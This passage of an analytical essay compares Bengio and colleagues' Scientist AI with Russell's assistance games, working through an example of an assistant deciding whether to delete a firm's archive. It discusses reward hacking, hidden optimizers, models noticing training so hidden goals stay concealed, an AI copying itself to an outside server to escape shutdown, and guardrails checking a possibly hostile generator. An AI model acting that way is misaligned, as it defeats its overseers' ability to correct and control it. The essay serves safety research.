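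It also applies to Russell's programme, though less directly. An agent that truly solved an assistance game would gain nothing from altering a computed reward, because its payoff is what the human wants. But training a neural network to play such a game requires computing a reward, and the network might learn to pursue that reward instead.

The other source of unwanted goals is imitation. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, whose goals include staying alive and getting their way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites Anthropic's finding that training on text about undesirable behaviours makes models more likely to reproduce them. Scientist AI is therefore supposed to learn without being rewarded for the effects of its answers, and without learning to talk as people do.

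### The 2025 design: theories first, then answers

The 2025 proposal has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each one a set of statements linked by cause and effect. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories. If D is the data and T is a theory, the calculation is:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

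Suppose the question is whether another usable copy of the firm's archive exists, and the only evidence is the old log entry. One theory is that the backup finished and nobody has touched the second machine since. The other is that somebody wiped the machine last spring. The first theory has a posterior probability of 0.6 and makes a usable copy 95% likely. The second has a posterior probability of 0.4 and makes one 5% likely, because some other copy might exist. The probability that a usable copy exists is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 95%, and an assistant relying on that answer might well have deleted the files.

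The theories consist of statements that are true or false, so the probabilities apply to events. A language model instead gives probabilities to words, splitting the probability of a statement among all the ways of saying it. With statements, the system can also calculate the probability of a chain of reasoning by multiplying the probability of each step given the steps before it.

A neural network approximates this average. Bengio and colleagues propose to train it partly on imaginary cases that the world model generates, using a training objective whose single best solution is the correct probability. More computing power should then bring the network closer to that probability, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous with more computing power. This contrast holds only if the network does approach the correct probability, and they accept that any real network will fall short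 of it.

The system also has no built-in drive to find out more. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories explain the past equally well, the system averages over both and doesn't look for an experiment that would decide between them. A human scientist would have to propose the experiment, or ask the system which experiment would be informative.

### A sentence goes through the 2026 design

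In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues keep the posterior as the target and describe the steps from raw text to a released answer. An employee of the firm wrote in the company chat, "The archive has a backup."

Contextualization comes first. It sorts everything into two kinds of record. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular person or organisation wrote something at a particular time and place. Applied to the archive, the rule would produce records like these:

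| Source | Record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | On 3 March an employee wrote in the firm's chat: "The archive has a backup" | Whether a backup exists |
| Scan of the main disk | The scan found one copy of the archive on this disk | Nothing about this disk |
| Old log | The log contains a line reporting a finished backup | Whether the backup worked and still exists |

The first record is true even if the employee is wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. A model that learned from the raw text would become more likely to repeat the claim. After contextualization, each new copy only adds evidence about who makes the claim and why. Because the records include their sources, the system can also learn which sources tend to be reliable.

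The Predictor, written Q, learns from a very large collection of such records. Someone who wants to know about the backup then asks for Q(y | x), the probability that the statement y, "The archive has a backup", is true given the context x, which includes the chat message and the log. That statement might get 71%, while "The employee will say that there is a backup" might get 97%, because the employee has just said so. A model that had only learned to imitate people would have trouble keeping these two questions apart. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" when its answers match the posterior and no preference about their effects has influenced them, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

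The Explainer supplies intermediate statements that bear on the question. For the backup, these might be "The employee has looked at the second machine this month" or "The employee is repeating what the old log reports". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the employee looked. If they did, a backup is 98% likely. If they didn't, the message adds almost nothing to the log, and a backup is 60% likely. The average is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 71%. If the Predictor's quick answer without the Explainer was 85%, its probabilities contradict one another, and training penalises such contradictions. The owner can also check the intermediate statements, for example by asking the employee whether they looked.

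Whenever someone has claimed X, the Explainer has to include the truth of X among its intermediate statements. This requirement is important during training because direct measurements and proofs are rare outside science and mathematics, so without it the Predictor would get little practice at judging whether ordinary claims are true.

The last part is the Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor that decides what to release. Before it releases the 71%, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail by querying it for the probability of a harmful event H, both if the answer is released and if nothing is. The designers choose what counts as H, which here is the permanent loss of files that the firm needs. The Scaffold compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 25%.

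Suppose the loss is 2% likely if the owner hears nothing and 6% likely if the owner hears "71%", because some owners would take that as permission to delete. The odds rise about threefold, so the log-odds rise by 1.14. If the designers set the threshold α at 0.5, the Scaffold withholds the answer and returns "noprediction". With α at 1.5, it would release the answer.

This rule assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false when, for example, the disk is about to fill up and stop the firm's payment system. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where doing nothing is the cautious choice, and leave the threshold for other cases to a separate analysis.

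### Whether the answers reflect what the Predictor has learned

The design depends on the Predictor learning that "The archive has a backup" refers to the actual disks. It might instead learn that the sentence means something like "a well-informed person would say that the archive has a backup". The two interpretations would get the same probability in most of the data and differ only where well-informed people are wrong, which is where an independent judgment would be most useful.

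Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect the intended meaning. A single fact can explain many records, such as the employee's message, the log entry, the scan and a colleague's complaint about the cost of the second machine. An explanation that refers only to what people say must account for each record separately, so it is longer and gets a lower prior probability. The argument is reasonable, but people's shared mistakes are also a compact explanation of what people write. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as a premise that experiments should test. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named the possibility that the meaning of such statements drifts during training. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't rule it out.

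Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned when its training never checks the relevant facts. A network might contain the information that a copy no longer exists and still give the answer people would expect. Bengio accepts a partial solution, treating the Predictor as a classifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, so people can rely on it when it answers "true" or "false" with high confidence.

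That guarantee seems to leave out most questions about harm, because a future loss of files is neither certainly true nor certainly false today. Bengio gets around this by asking about the probability instead. "The probability of losing the files is between 5% and 10%, given the data" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false. A guardrail can use questions of this form and refuse whenever the answer is "unknown". It is hard to predict how often such a guardrail would refuse, and a system that refused most requests would be safe but not very useful.

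Bengio and colleagues admit that the Explainer can only bring out what the Predictor can express in words, and some of what the network has learned might not be expressible that way. They argue that their safety result doesn't depend on solving this problem, because a network with hidden information does damage only if its harm estimates are wrong in a coordinated way. The safety of the design therefore depends on how likely training is to produce coordinated errors.

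### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training never favours a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. Suppose two Predictors match the data equally well, but people who used the first would come to rely on it and buy it more computers, while people who used the second would lose interest. Training must have no tendency to favour the first.

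This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out less obvious kinds of selection, such as saving several versions of the Predictor during training and releasing the one that made the fewest mistakes in a trial with users. If a version's answers influenced events, its low error rate could reflect that influence. Records of what happened after release may go into a later dataset, but only as ordinary evidence about the world. Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid any feedback loop in which deployment results decide which Predictors come next. A company would create such a loop by dropping the versions its customers dislike.

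The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, as the guardrail requires. One proposed way to train it for this is to base its explanations of the past only on past data, and its forecasts on those explanations. Errors in the forecasts may change how it forecasts, but a barrier in the training procedure stops them from changing the explanations. The Predictor therefore cannot improve its forecasting score by changing how it explains the past.

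They also give a formal test of consequence invariance. Possible futures can be shuffled in ways that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as by swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. For any such shuffle, a consequence-invariant training process must treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart identically. If it rewarded the first for making heads happen, it would have to reward the second equally for making tails happen, so it could not be selecting for heads.

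The worked example is a point that starts at zero on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The movement is mostly random, but the Predictor's published forecast can change the odds. Left and right are mirror images, so the test requires any push left at 3 to be matched by an equal push right at −3. A Predictor that passes cannot steer the point towards 5 from everywhere, because that would require a push right at both 3 and −3. But it can steer the point towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

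That exception matters because the test protects only against goals that some symmetry can turn into a different goal. The real world has fewer neat symmetries than a number line, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many of the relevant ones the Predictor's questions can express. They also describe the requirement as hard to check from a system's behaviour, so in practice people would have to check the training procedure.

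### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training starts from a network with random settings, which is too incoherent to have goals, and it aims at the posterior, which has none. Most of the risk lies on the way between them. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on it:

P(the Predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a harmful event H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The designers choose both H and A_safe. One proposed example of H is the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server.

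R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. If all the Predictors that random settings could produce are sorted into bands by their distance from the posterior, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band.

At any step, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, which was at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, which completes the proof. If one in a billion random Predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training could multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the limit would be 1, so the theorem would give no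 guarantee.

The argument therefore depends on how large the two factors are. Nobody has measured either, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that both are small.

Their argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game lasts about a hundred moves, a random player has about a 1 in 10^200 chance of making only good moves. The 2026 paper has a similar calculation for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose seriously harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

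An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats each Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each question the Predictor could answer. Suppose the space has a billion dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, those 10,000 contain on average one hundred-thousandth of the total squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least ten times that share, the formula implies that at most about 10^(−30,000) of directions are dangerous.

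But real networks generalise, so their errors don't fall in random directions. A network that misjudges one manipulative conversation is likely to misjudge similar ones for the same reason. A single flaw could therefore produce ten thousand errors that would be very unlikely to occur together if they were independent. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is whatever the true fraction is. They also concede that the geometric estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that random networks favour. I think this is the weakest point in the argument, because the theorem applies to the real case but the very small numbers come from simplified ones.

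The same difficulty affects the paper's reply to another objection, that training might produce a hidden optimizer, a part of the network that pursues a goal that training never rewarded. The paper argues that such a part, whatever its origin, can do harm only by making the guardrail underestimate danger repeatedly, and that Predictors with this pattern of errors are rare at every distance from the posterior. But a hidden optimizer is the kind of single mechanism that would easily coordinate many errors. A good Predictor also has to model people who scheme, so it would already have some of the machinery for scheming.

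R_shell is, in effect, the risk from drawing networks at random until one predicts well. Few people would assume without argument that such a network had no goals, and nobody can check this by sampling, because random networks almost never predict well.

The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, if a property it rewards happened to correlate with danger. The authors suggest looking for such accidents by checking whether the quantities training uses, such as the size and direction of its corrections, help identify dangerous Predictors among equally accurate ones. They also suggest searching for dangerous Predictors in each band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

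The theorem also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to steer the posterior towards harm, and that the guardrail is adequate when the ideal posterior runs it. The threshold on single answers doesn't guarantee an adequate guardrail, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a disaster. The theorem defines danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes. If nothing in the data hints that somebody wiped the second machine, even a perfect Predictor will overestimate the probability that a backup exists, and the firm may lose its files.

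A simpler result doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the complete system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover the danger of an unsafe Predictor during training, which the theorem is meant to address.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could build an agent around a Predictor that has no goals, using a method that Bengio and colleagues themselves described in 2025. A program asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. For the firm's disk, the program could list a thousand possible actions, ask for the probability that each one would free enough space by Friday, and take the most promising. The probabilities would not be biased by any goal, but the program would still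 pursue free space as skilfully as the Predictor's knowledge allows, and would delete the archive if that was the most promising action.

The distinction between an agent and a Predictor still matters. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so its answer may change when people change how they plan to respond. An honest Predictor gives the same probability whatever the person asking plans to do with it, unless the answer itself would change the outcome. People who put a Predictor into a loop can also take it out, and it has no reason to resist. The goal is written in the loop's code, where an auditor can read it.

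For this reason, the 2026 design puts any agency in the Scaffold, and the Predictor checks the actions the Scaffold proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a similar division between a generator, which is free to invent ideas and arguments, and a neutral estimator, which judges them. The generator can be allowed to produce misleading arguments because nothing happens without the estimator's approval. The idea comes from mathematics, where a simple, reliable checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source.

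Checking proposals from a capable and possibly hostile generator is harder than checking proofs, because a proof follows fixed rules, while an estimate of harm can be wrong and the generator may find the cases where it is. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Their 2026 theorem doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor, so the safety argument for the Predictor is much more developed than the one for the systems that would use it.

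This gap also matters for competition. Companies want AI that carries out tasks, so a firm with a goal-directed system might outcompete a firm that has only a source of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that the complete system can search the web, run code and query databases, as long as the results enter the Predictor as contextualized information and never as a reward. They also claim that contextualized data lose nothing that a language model could learn from the original text, so the Predictor should be able to match a language model's abilities with the same data and computing power. They write that they have not tested this claim, which is about what is possible in principle. A system that learns by acting and seeing what happens may need less computing power to reach the same level. If so, developers under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to go back to rewards.

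### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains definitions, requirements and proofs but no experiments with the design. It sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It treats the steps from text to reliable factual answers as premises for later work to test. In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. They also described an open problem in the training, which is getting accurate answers to questions about what would happen if the system gave a different answer from the one it actually gives.

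LawZero's *Research* page, which omits the July 2026 paper, lists one experimental paper, a study of existing language models. While the models read a particular sentence, the researchers interfered with their internal activity, either by switching off part of it, as developers sometimes do during training, or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence was affected. Models from three families, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, often answered with perfect accuracy. With a few examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signs to notice that it is in training, which would help a model with hidden goals behave well only during training. The experiment supports the worry behind Scientist AI but doesn't test the design.

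The 2025 plan had a quicker first stage, in which developers would adapt an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate harm, and use it as a guardrail for other systems. The full design is trained from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals. An adapted model could still provide useful evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing its answers to "X" with its answers to "someone said that X", and checking whether its answers stay the same when the question is reworded or translated. They would also test it on subjects where the training data contained claims but almost no established facts, such as whether a small firm's old files have a backup.

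## Are human wishes just one more unknown in a model of the world?

Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the owner wants the archive kept, using the same arithmetic it uses for the backup. If nothing more is involved, uncertainty about objectives is a special case of uncertainty about theories, and a good enough model of the world contains what Russell's machines are trying to learn.

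### Why a world model seems to cover wishes

People are part of the world, and their wishes cause things that a machine can observe. An owner who wants the archive kept will go on paying for the disk, object if a colleague proposes deleting it, and perhaps mention an old client in the firm's chat. A theory that explains these observations will include the owner's wish as one of their causes.

Wishes and facts are also hard to estimate separately. If a colleague suggests deleting the archive and the owner shrugs, the owner may not care about the files, or may believe that the second machine still holds a copy. A system that estimated only wishes would interpret the shrug as indifference. A system that estimated wishes and facts together would divide the probability between the two explanations. If it later learned that somebody had wiped the second machine, it would treat the shrug as weaker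 evidence of permission.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues include human wishes in what their Scientist AI is uncertain about. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In an apocryphal story they retell, a nail factory made enormous numbers of tiny, useless nails when its quota counted nails, and huge, equally useless ones when the quota went by weight. The harder a system optimises for an approximation of what people want, the further the result can drift from what they want. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose an AI that stays uncertain about how the world works, "including human intentions", and acts conservatively because of that uncertainty. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new and cite the Berkeley group's work from 2016 as a precedent.

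### Reading one rule in several ways

The 2025 proposal applies this idea in its interpretation check. Safety rules written in words never cover every case, and a list of everything unacceptable could be exponentially long, so Bengio and colleagues treat the meaning of a rule as another unknown. The Scientist AI generates plausible readings of the rule, then estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

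Suppose the owner's rule is "delete nothing important", and the assistant proposes deleting the archive. Three readings of "important" might look like this:

| "Important" files are those that... | Probability that the owner meant this | Probability that deletion breaks the rule, read this way |
|---|---|---|
| somebody still uses | 60% | 1% |
| a law or contract obliges the firm to keep | 30% | 10% |
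| the firm could not replace | 10% | 41% |

The 41% follows from the earlier estimate that a usable second copy exists with probability 59%.

The paper states the blocking rule in three ways, which give different results in this case. One passage uses the expected probability of harm, averaged over the readings, which is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.41, or 7.7%. In another, the action is blocked if any plausible reading gives a probability of violation above the threshold, so only the highest probability matters, which is 41% under the strictest reading. The description of the check itself uses the probability of violating at least one reading, which is about 47% if the three possible violations are independent. With a threshold of 15%, the first rule lets the assistant delete the archive, and the other two block it.

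Averaging can be surprisingly permissive. If the assistant learned for certain that no other copy existed, the average would rise only to 13.6% and the deletion would still go ahead, because a reading with a weight of 10% can add at most 10 percentage points to the average. That fits badly with the paper's aim of rejecting actions even when only some sufficiently plausible interpretations make them dangerous.

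Following the strictest reading has the opposite fault. Suppose there is a fourth reading, with a probability of 1%, on which every file is important. The average rises only from 7.7% to 8.6%, but any deletion would certainly violate the new reading, so the strictest-reading rule would forbid the assistant to clear out even temporary files. The rule therefore needs a cut-off below which a reading no longer counts as plausible, and its effect depends heavily on where the designers set it. For a permanent loss, a strict rule with a sensible cut-off looks better than an average. But none of the three wordings accounts for how bad each violation would be, which the assistance game does by weighing a loss of 30 against a gain of 10.

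The interpretation check does part of what an assistance game does. What a rule means depends largely on what its author wanted, so assigning probabilities to its possible readings means assigning probabilities to what the author might have wanted. Both approaches therefore need evidence that distinguishes one possible wish from another.

### Behaviour does not separate wishes from mistakes

The noisily rational model from the assistance game illustrates the difficulty. The owner allows a deletion worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), which depends only on U multiplied by the owner's reliability, β. If deletion is worth −30 and β is 0.1, the owner stops it 95% of the time. An owner who wants the archive gone, with U at +30, but strongly tends to choose against their own interests, with β at −0.1, also stops it 95% of the time.

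The second explanation is implausible, but the owner's choices give no reason to reject it. Each choice multiplies the probability of both explanations by the same factor, so their ratio never changes from the prior. An assistant that initially considered them equally likely would still do so after a thousand choices, and the expected value of deletion would be 0. Assistance games usually avoid this by assuming that β is positive.

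Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains everything the person wants, paired with a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help.

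Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the best action unchanged, and others can be removed by watching a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the theorem is harmful, and watching a person in more environments does not remove it. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others, they show that for any policy a machine adopts, some reward function compatible with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

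The natural reply is that these explanations are contrived, and that a sensible learner prefers simple ones. Scientist AI has such a preference built in, because its prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory. But the contrived explanations turn out to be short. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose somebody writes a sensible program describing the owner, with modules for sentimentality, forgetfulness and fear of loss. Running it produces the owner's behaviour in every situation. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of these descriptions:

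- The owner wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The owner is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, typing errors included.
- The owner always picks the worst option, and wants the opposite of everything they do.

Each description is therefore at most a few lines longer than the sensible program. The same construction works if it starts from the shortest program that fits the owner's behaviour, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of every wish in the sensible description, and reversing the planner to match, gives another description of the same behaviour that is only about two minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no good reason to believe that the owner wants the archive kept rather than deleted.

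The result assumes a programming language in which these conversions take little code, and it shows only that the lengths are close. Under an exponential prior, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter description about a thousand times more probable, so a particular language could favour the right sign, but only by luck. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is considerably longer than the contrived ones because of how much detail it must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description must include the size of such effects in every situation. It must also take a position on what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures, within one culture, and even with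 their own earlier opinions.

### What would break the tie

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A machine could have them too. Noisy rationality is one, but it is too strong because it treats every bias as random error. A preference for simple explanations is too weak on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann see room for assumptions of intermediate strength. They describe one attempt as promising, which trains a model of the planner that starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to a person who errs systematically.

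They are more doubtful about a second solution. Many biases may be good shortcuts for a creature with limited time to think, in the environment where its ancestors lived. If so, someone who knew that environment could infer people's wishes from their behaviour. This assumes that human goals are roughly the goals of evolution, which they say is certainly false.

Besides a record of choices, a Scientist AI's data would include countless people explaining themselves, in sentences such as "I only kept it out of habit". The theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and a person with reversed wishes could also describe them in reverse. But using this evidence requires only the modest assumption that people usually mean roughly what they say about what they want. Scientist AI can't simply assume even that, since contextualization would record "I need those" as something the owner said.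 Its designers generally expect the Predictor to get from claims to facts because one fact explains many records compactly. This seems plausible for the backup, but for wishes, an explanation with the wishes reversed covers the same records and is about as compact.

All compatible explanations predict the same behaviour, so they agree on whether the owner will complain within a month of the deletion. They disagree only about the reasons for the behaviour, such as whether the owner needs the files. A guardrail's designers could therefore avoid the theorem by defining harm as a complaint. But the guardrail would then protect the owner only from losses the owner notices and objects to, and a missing contract that nobody looked for would not count as harm.

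### Perhaps there is no single set of wishes to find

The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding the person's reward function. Another objection is that the person doesn't have one. The assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that human values don't have this form. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty share no common measure. On this view, people can't discover the right weights for their values because there are none.

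Suppose the archive contains personnel files on former employees. Keeping them lets the firm answer for how it treated those people, and deleting them protects their privacy. If an owner who is torn valued the two options equally, a small extra advantage, such as saving ten euros a month by deleting the files, should settle the matter. An owner who is still torn was probably not comparing two equal numbers. A defender of utility functions can reply that the owner has exact values for both options but doesn't know them very well, and no simple test shows whether this is right.

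An assistant that gives a probability of 60% to "privacy matters more to the owner" and 40% to "accountability matters more" assumes that one of these is true and that more evidence could reveal which. If Berlin is right, the owner may hold both values with no fixed way to trade one off against the other, and the assistant could spend years gathering evidence on a question that has no answer.

The usual technical response is to score each option separately on each value instead of combining the values on one scale. The system then discards an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement, but points out that the system must eventually choose among the options that remain. To do so, it has to weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and he thinks asking every time would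 not work at scale.

Spizzirri overstates his argument when he says that Berlin's critique shows the assumption to be false. He later makes the point conditional, writing that no consistent utility function can fully represent human values if Berlin is correct. Berlin's position is influential but disputed. Even if it is true, a utility function may be a good approximation when the values at stake rarely conflict, and most files on a full disk raise no conflict between privacy and accountability. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with narrow tasks and outside monitoring. His main concern is autonomous systems that change the world in which people wrote the specification.

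The objection affects the two programmes differently. In an assistance game, every possible goal θ gives a number to every outcome. The AI has no hypothesis in which such numbers don't exist, so no amount of evidence can lead it to that conclusion. A Scientist AI's theories are sets of statements, and these can include the claim that the owner holds two values with no exchange rate between them. Its guardrail still has to allow or block the deletion, though. Suppose the firm has a second rule, against holding personal data longer than necessary. Deleting the personnel files may break the first rule, and keeping them may break the second. A guardrail that only checks proposed actions will block the deletion, so the files stay without anybody having weighed the two rules against each other.

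### A predicted wish is not yet a reason to serve it

Knowing what someone wants doesn't settle whether to help, hinder or ignore them. A good poker player works out what the other players want in order to beat them. The owner of an archive might want it gone because it documents a fraud, and predicting that wish perfectly wouldn't show that anybody should act on it.

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no collection of facts about what is the case implies a conclusion about what ought to be done. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of this gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". Spizzirri applies the same point to records of human choices. Somebody who prefers answer A to answer B may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or a wish to fit in. They may also have misunderstood the options or be trying to influence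 what the AI does later. The record is the same in every case. Even if it included the motive, it would not settle whether others ought to respect the choice.

In their 2025 account of agency, Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry, because having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite. The data can determine the probability that the owner wants the archive, but not whether the system should side with the owner, because a system that worked against the owner could hold the same probability.

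Russell's programme deals with this by stipulation. His first principle is that the machine should realise human preferences, and the assistance game implements it by giving both players the same reward. This is a moral decision by the designers, and it could not have been derived from observing the owner. Scientist AI leaves the decision out of its Predictor, which affects how the system treats moral statements in its data.

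### How Scientist AI treats moral claims

If an employee writes "It would be wrong to delete those files" in a firm's chat, contextualization turns the sentence into a record that the employee wrote it. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that this avoids taking sides on whether moral sentences can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think such sentences express attitudes and are neither, and other philosophers disagree, but both groups can accept that somebody said "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues apply the same treatment to "Hello!", which makes no claim, and to "Red is the best color", which looks like a factual claim but expresses a taste.

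The guarantees of accuracy then apply only to claims that are definitely either true or false. Bengio and colleagues add, for readers who believe in moral truths, that the system, like human scientists, has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth".

This neutrality is harder to maintain at the next stage, where the Explainer has to consider whether each recorded claim is true. If that includes the employee's claim, the Predictor must assign a probability to "it would be wrong to delete those files", which on the non-cognitivist view is neither true nor false. If it doesn't, somebody has to separate moral claims from factual ones, as the paper's restriction to statements that are true or false seems to require. But excluding a moral claim because it is neither true nor false takes a side in the dispute that the records were meant to avoid.

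Even if moral truths exist, we should expect the Predictor to struggle with them. A real backup would help explain the log entry, but it is much less clear that the wrongness of deleting the files helps explain why the employee wrote the sentence. The employee's upbringing, loyalty to old clients and fear of a lawsuit could explain it just as well, whether or not the deletion would be wrong. It is therefore right not to promise that the Predictor will learn moral truths.

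The Predictor can still estimate many things that people would want to know before making a moral decision, such as how many of the staff would object, whether a former client would suffer, or whether the owner would regret the deletion in a year. But the designers make the moral decisions when they choose which events count as harm and how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, they chose "the permanent loss of files that the firm needs" as the harm, and the word "needs" already contains a judgment about which of the firm's wishes deserve protection.

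### One posterior, different behaviour

Suppose three programs share the same posterior, with an 80% probability that the owner has no use for the archive and a 20% probability that the owner needs it. An assistance-game agent calculates that asking has a higher expected value than deleting, so it proposes the deletion and waits. The Predictor, asked whether the owner needs the files, outputs 20%. An extortionist's program encrypts the archive and demands a ransom, because a 20% chance that the owner needs the files is high enough to justify the attempt. The programs have the same beliefs about the owner but differ in whether they are rewarded for satisfying the owner's wishes, for exploiting them, or for neither.

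The separation can exist inside a single system. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, kept its estimates of the blueprint separate from the search that chose its moves. Without the reward and the search, it would still have a model of what the person wanted, but it would build nothing.

Human wishes can therefore be one more unknown in a model of the world, provided that the model includes an assumption connecting behaviour to wishes. Both programmes need that assumption, but an error in it would affect them differently. Suppose an error led both systems to infer the opposite of what the owner wants. The assistance-game agent would use all its skill to delete the files the owner values most. The Scientist AI guardrail would approve that deletion if another program proposed it, and would block harmless deletions.

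## Asking people or refusing to act: what each kind of uncertainty buys

When the owner asks for more space, an assistance-game agent proposes deleting the archive and waits for an answer. A Scientist AI guardrail estimates the probability that the deletion causes harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. Either response can save the files. Even if both systems have a correct model of the owner and of the world, so that the truth is always among the hypotheses they consider, asking and refusing have different drawbacks and stop protecting the owner under different conditions.

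### When asking stops being worthwhile

The assistant initially assigns a 20% chance that the owner needs the archive. Two independent observations, each five times as likely if the owner doesn't need the files, lower that chance to about 1%. Deleting at once is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6, while asking an owner who never errs is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 30 = 9.39, so the assistant deletes the archive without asking.

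| Chance that the owner needs the archive | Delete at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.39 |

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, G the gain if it isn't, and ε the chance of a wrong answer. Asking beats acting when:

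p × L × (1 − ε) > (1 − p) × G × ε

The left side is the average loss that correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the average gain lost to mistaken refusals. With the 5% error rate, the two sides are equal when p is about 1.7%, and below that the assistant stops asking.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss were 30,000 instead of 30, the assistant would ask before deleting the archive unless it was more than 99.998% sure that the owner didn't need it. People would mostly want this. Someone who has worked with an assistant for years doesn't want to be asked about every temporary file, but does want to be asked before the assistant does something that could be disastrous. The difficulty is that the AI estimates p, L and ε itself.

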